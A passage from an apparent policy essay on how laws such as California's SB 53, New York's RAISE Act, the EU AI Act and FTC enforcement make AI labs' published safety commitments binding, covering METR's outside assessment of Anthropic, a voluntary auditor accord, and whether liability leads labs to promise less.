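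A good argument for keeping the documents separate is that a lab can then set goals it can't guarantee it will meet. If they were combined, a lawyer worried about fines would probably advise deleting a goal like Anthropic's "moonshot" security research. The drawback is that customers and recruits may hear mostly about the ambitious document while the state enforces the other one. Anthropic supported SB 53 in the legislature, so it wasn't trying to avoid legal duties altogether.

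### New York, Europe and federal law

Several other laws apply to the same promises, with very different penalties.

| Law | What it makes binding | Largest penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The lab's own framework, and statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
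| EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce the most serious risks, which a lab can meet by following the code of practice | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims that are likely to mislead customers | Usually an order at first, and fines for breaking the order | Long in force |

New York's law resembles California's SB 53 but adds a new office to oversee the labs. Neither law would apply if Congress overrode state AI laws.

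The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance with the Act by signing the code, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to satisfy the Act some other way. A 3% fine on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation and large enough for a manager to cite in a business case.

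American regulators have also punished false claims about AI under laws much older than the technology. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $400,000 between them for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as having zero gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised. IntelliVision agreed to stop making unsupported claims but paid no fine.

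The IntelliVision case is the closest of these to safety marketing, and it succeeded because the claim of "zero bias" was specific enough to check. American courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery", which nobody is supposed to rely on, so a court probably wouldn't find a phrase like "a strong commitment to AI safety" false. There seems to be no federal case yet against a frontier lab for misdescribing how it manages catastrophic risk.

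A safety claim carries more legal risk once a company is listed, because investors can sue over false statements that affected its share price. Anthropic has faced this risk since its shares began trading in November. But investors sue over their own losses, so the risk gives a company more reason to describe its safety work accurately than to do more of it.

### Who looks inside?

A regulator who relies on a lab's own reports will miss whatever the lab leaves out. Outside reviewers can help, and in November 2026 one publicly disagreed with a lab about an important measurement.

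METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

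Five days after the first assessment appeared, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its conditional promises to delay a model apply once it meets that threshold. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests the assessment may have had some influence, but Anthropic could already have been preparing the announcement.

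Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgment. METR can embarrass a lab, but it lacks the leverage of the Greek exporters' foreign partners, who could stop buying from them.

The White House is now asking more companies to undergo outside checks. Under a voluntary accord signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will check against are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them.

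A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, but it will matter more what the auditor may see, whether the auditor can test models itself, and whether the public learns of a failure. Compulsory outside audits brought no clear improvement under Responsible Care. The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC has acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in a voluntary privacy arrangement between the United States and the EU, and it could do the same to companies that falsely claim to be meeting the accord.

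### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

The usual objection is that a company will make fewer commitments if it can be fined for breaking them, and companies do have that incentive. SB 53 requires a lab to publish a framework on certain subjects, but the lab decides how demanding the framework will be. A cautious lawyer would replace "will" with "may", and a date with "as appropriate".

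A lab that promises less because of legal liability may still do more safety work. Suppose a lab promises ten weeks of testing before each release. With no penalty for breaking the promise, the lab keeps it half the time and otherwise does no testing, so its models get five weeks on average. If liability leads the lab to promise only six weeks but keep the promise nine times in ten, the average rises to 5.4 weeks. If the lab instead promises four weeks and keeps that promise equally often, the average falls to 3.6. Whether liability helps depends on how far the promise shrinks and how often the lab was breaking it before, and nobody outside the labs has good figures for either.

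There is little sign so far that these laws led companies to weaken their published frameworks. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind loosened parts of theirs between April and September 2025, before California enacted SB 53. They may have anticipated the law, since legislators debated the bill for much of that year, but they were also under pressure from competitors.

Fear of fines probably wasn't the main reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, even though SB 53 had taken effect shortly before. Anthropic made the change in its voluntary policy, which it had already separated from the framework it uses to comply with the law. It also added new duties to that policy at the same time, and we would expect a company mainly worried about fines to avoid new promises.

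The safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all predate SB 53, so their scores could serve as the baseline for a better test. Researchers could score the current versions on the same 65 criteria and compare the change with the change at companies too small for the law to cover. They would need to score each lab's voluntary and compliance documents both separately and together. Otherwise, a lab that had only moved its boldest promises from one document to the other would seem to have dropped them.
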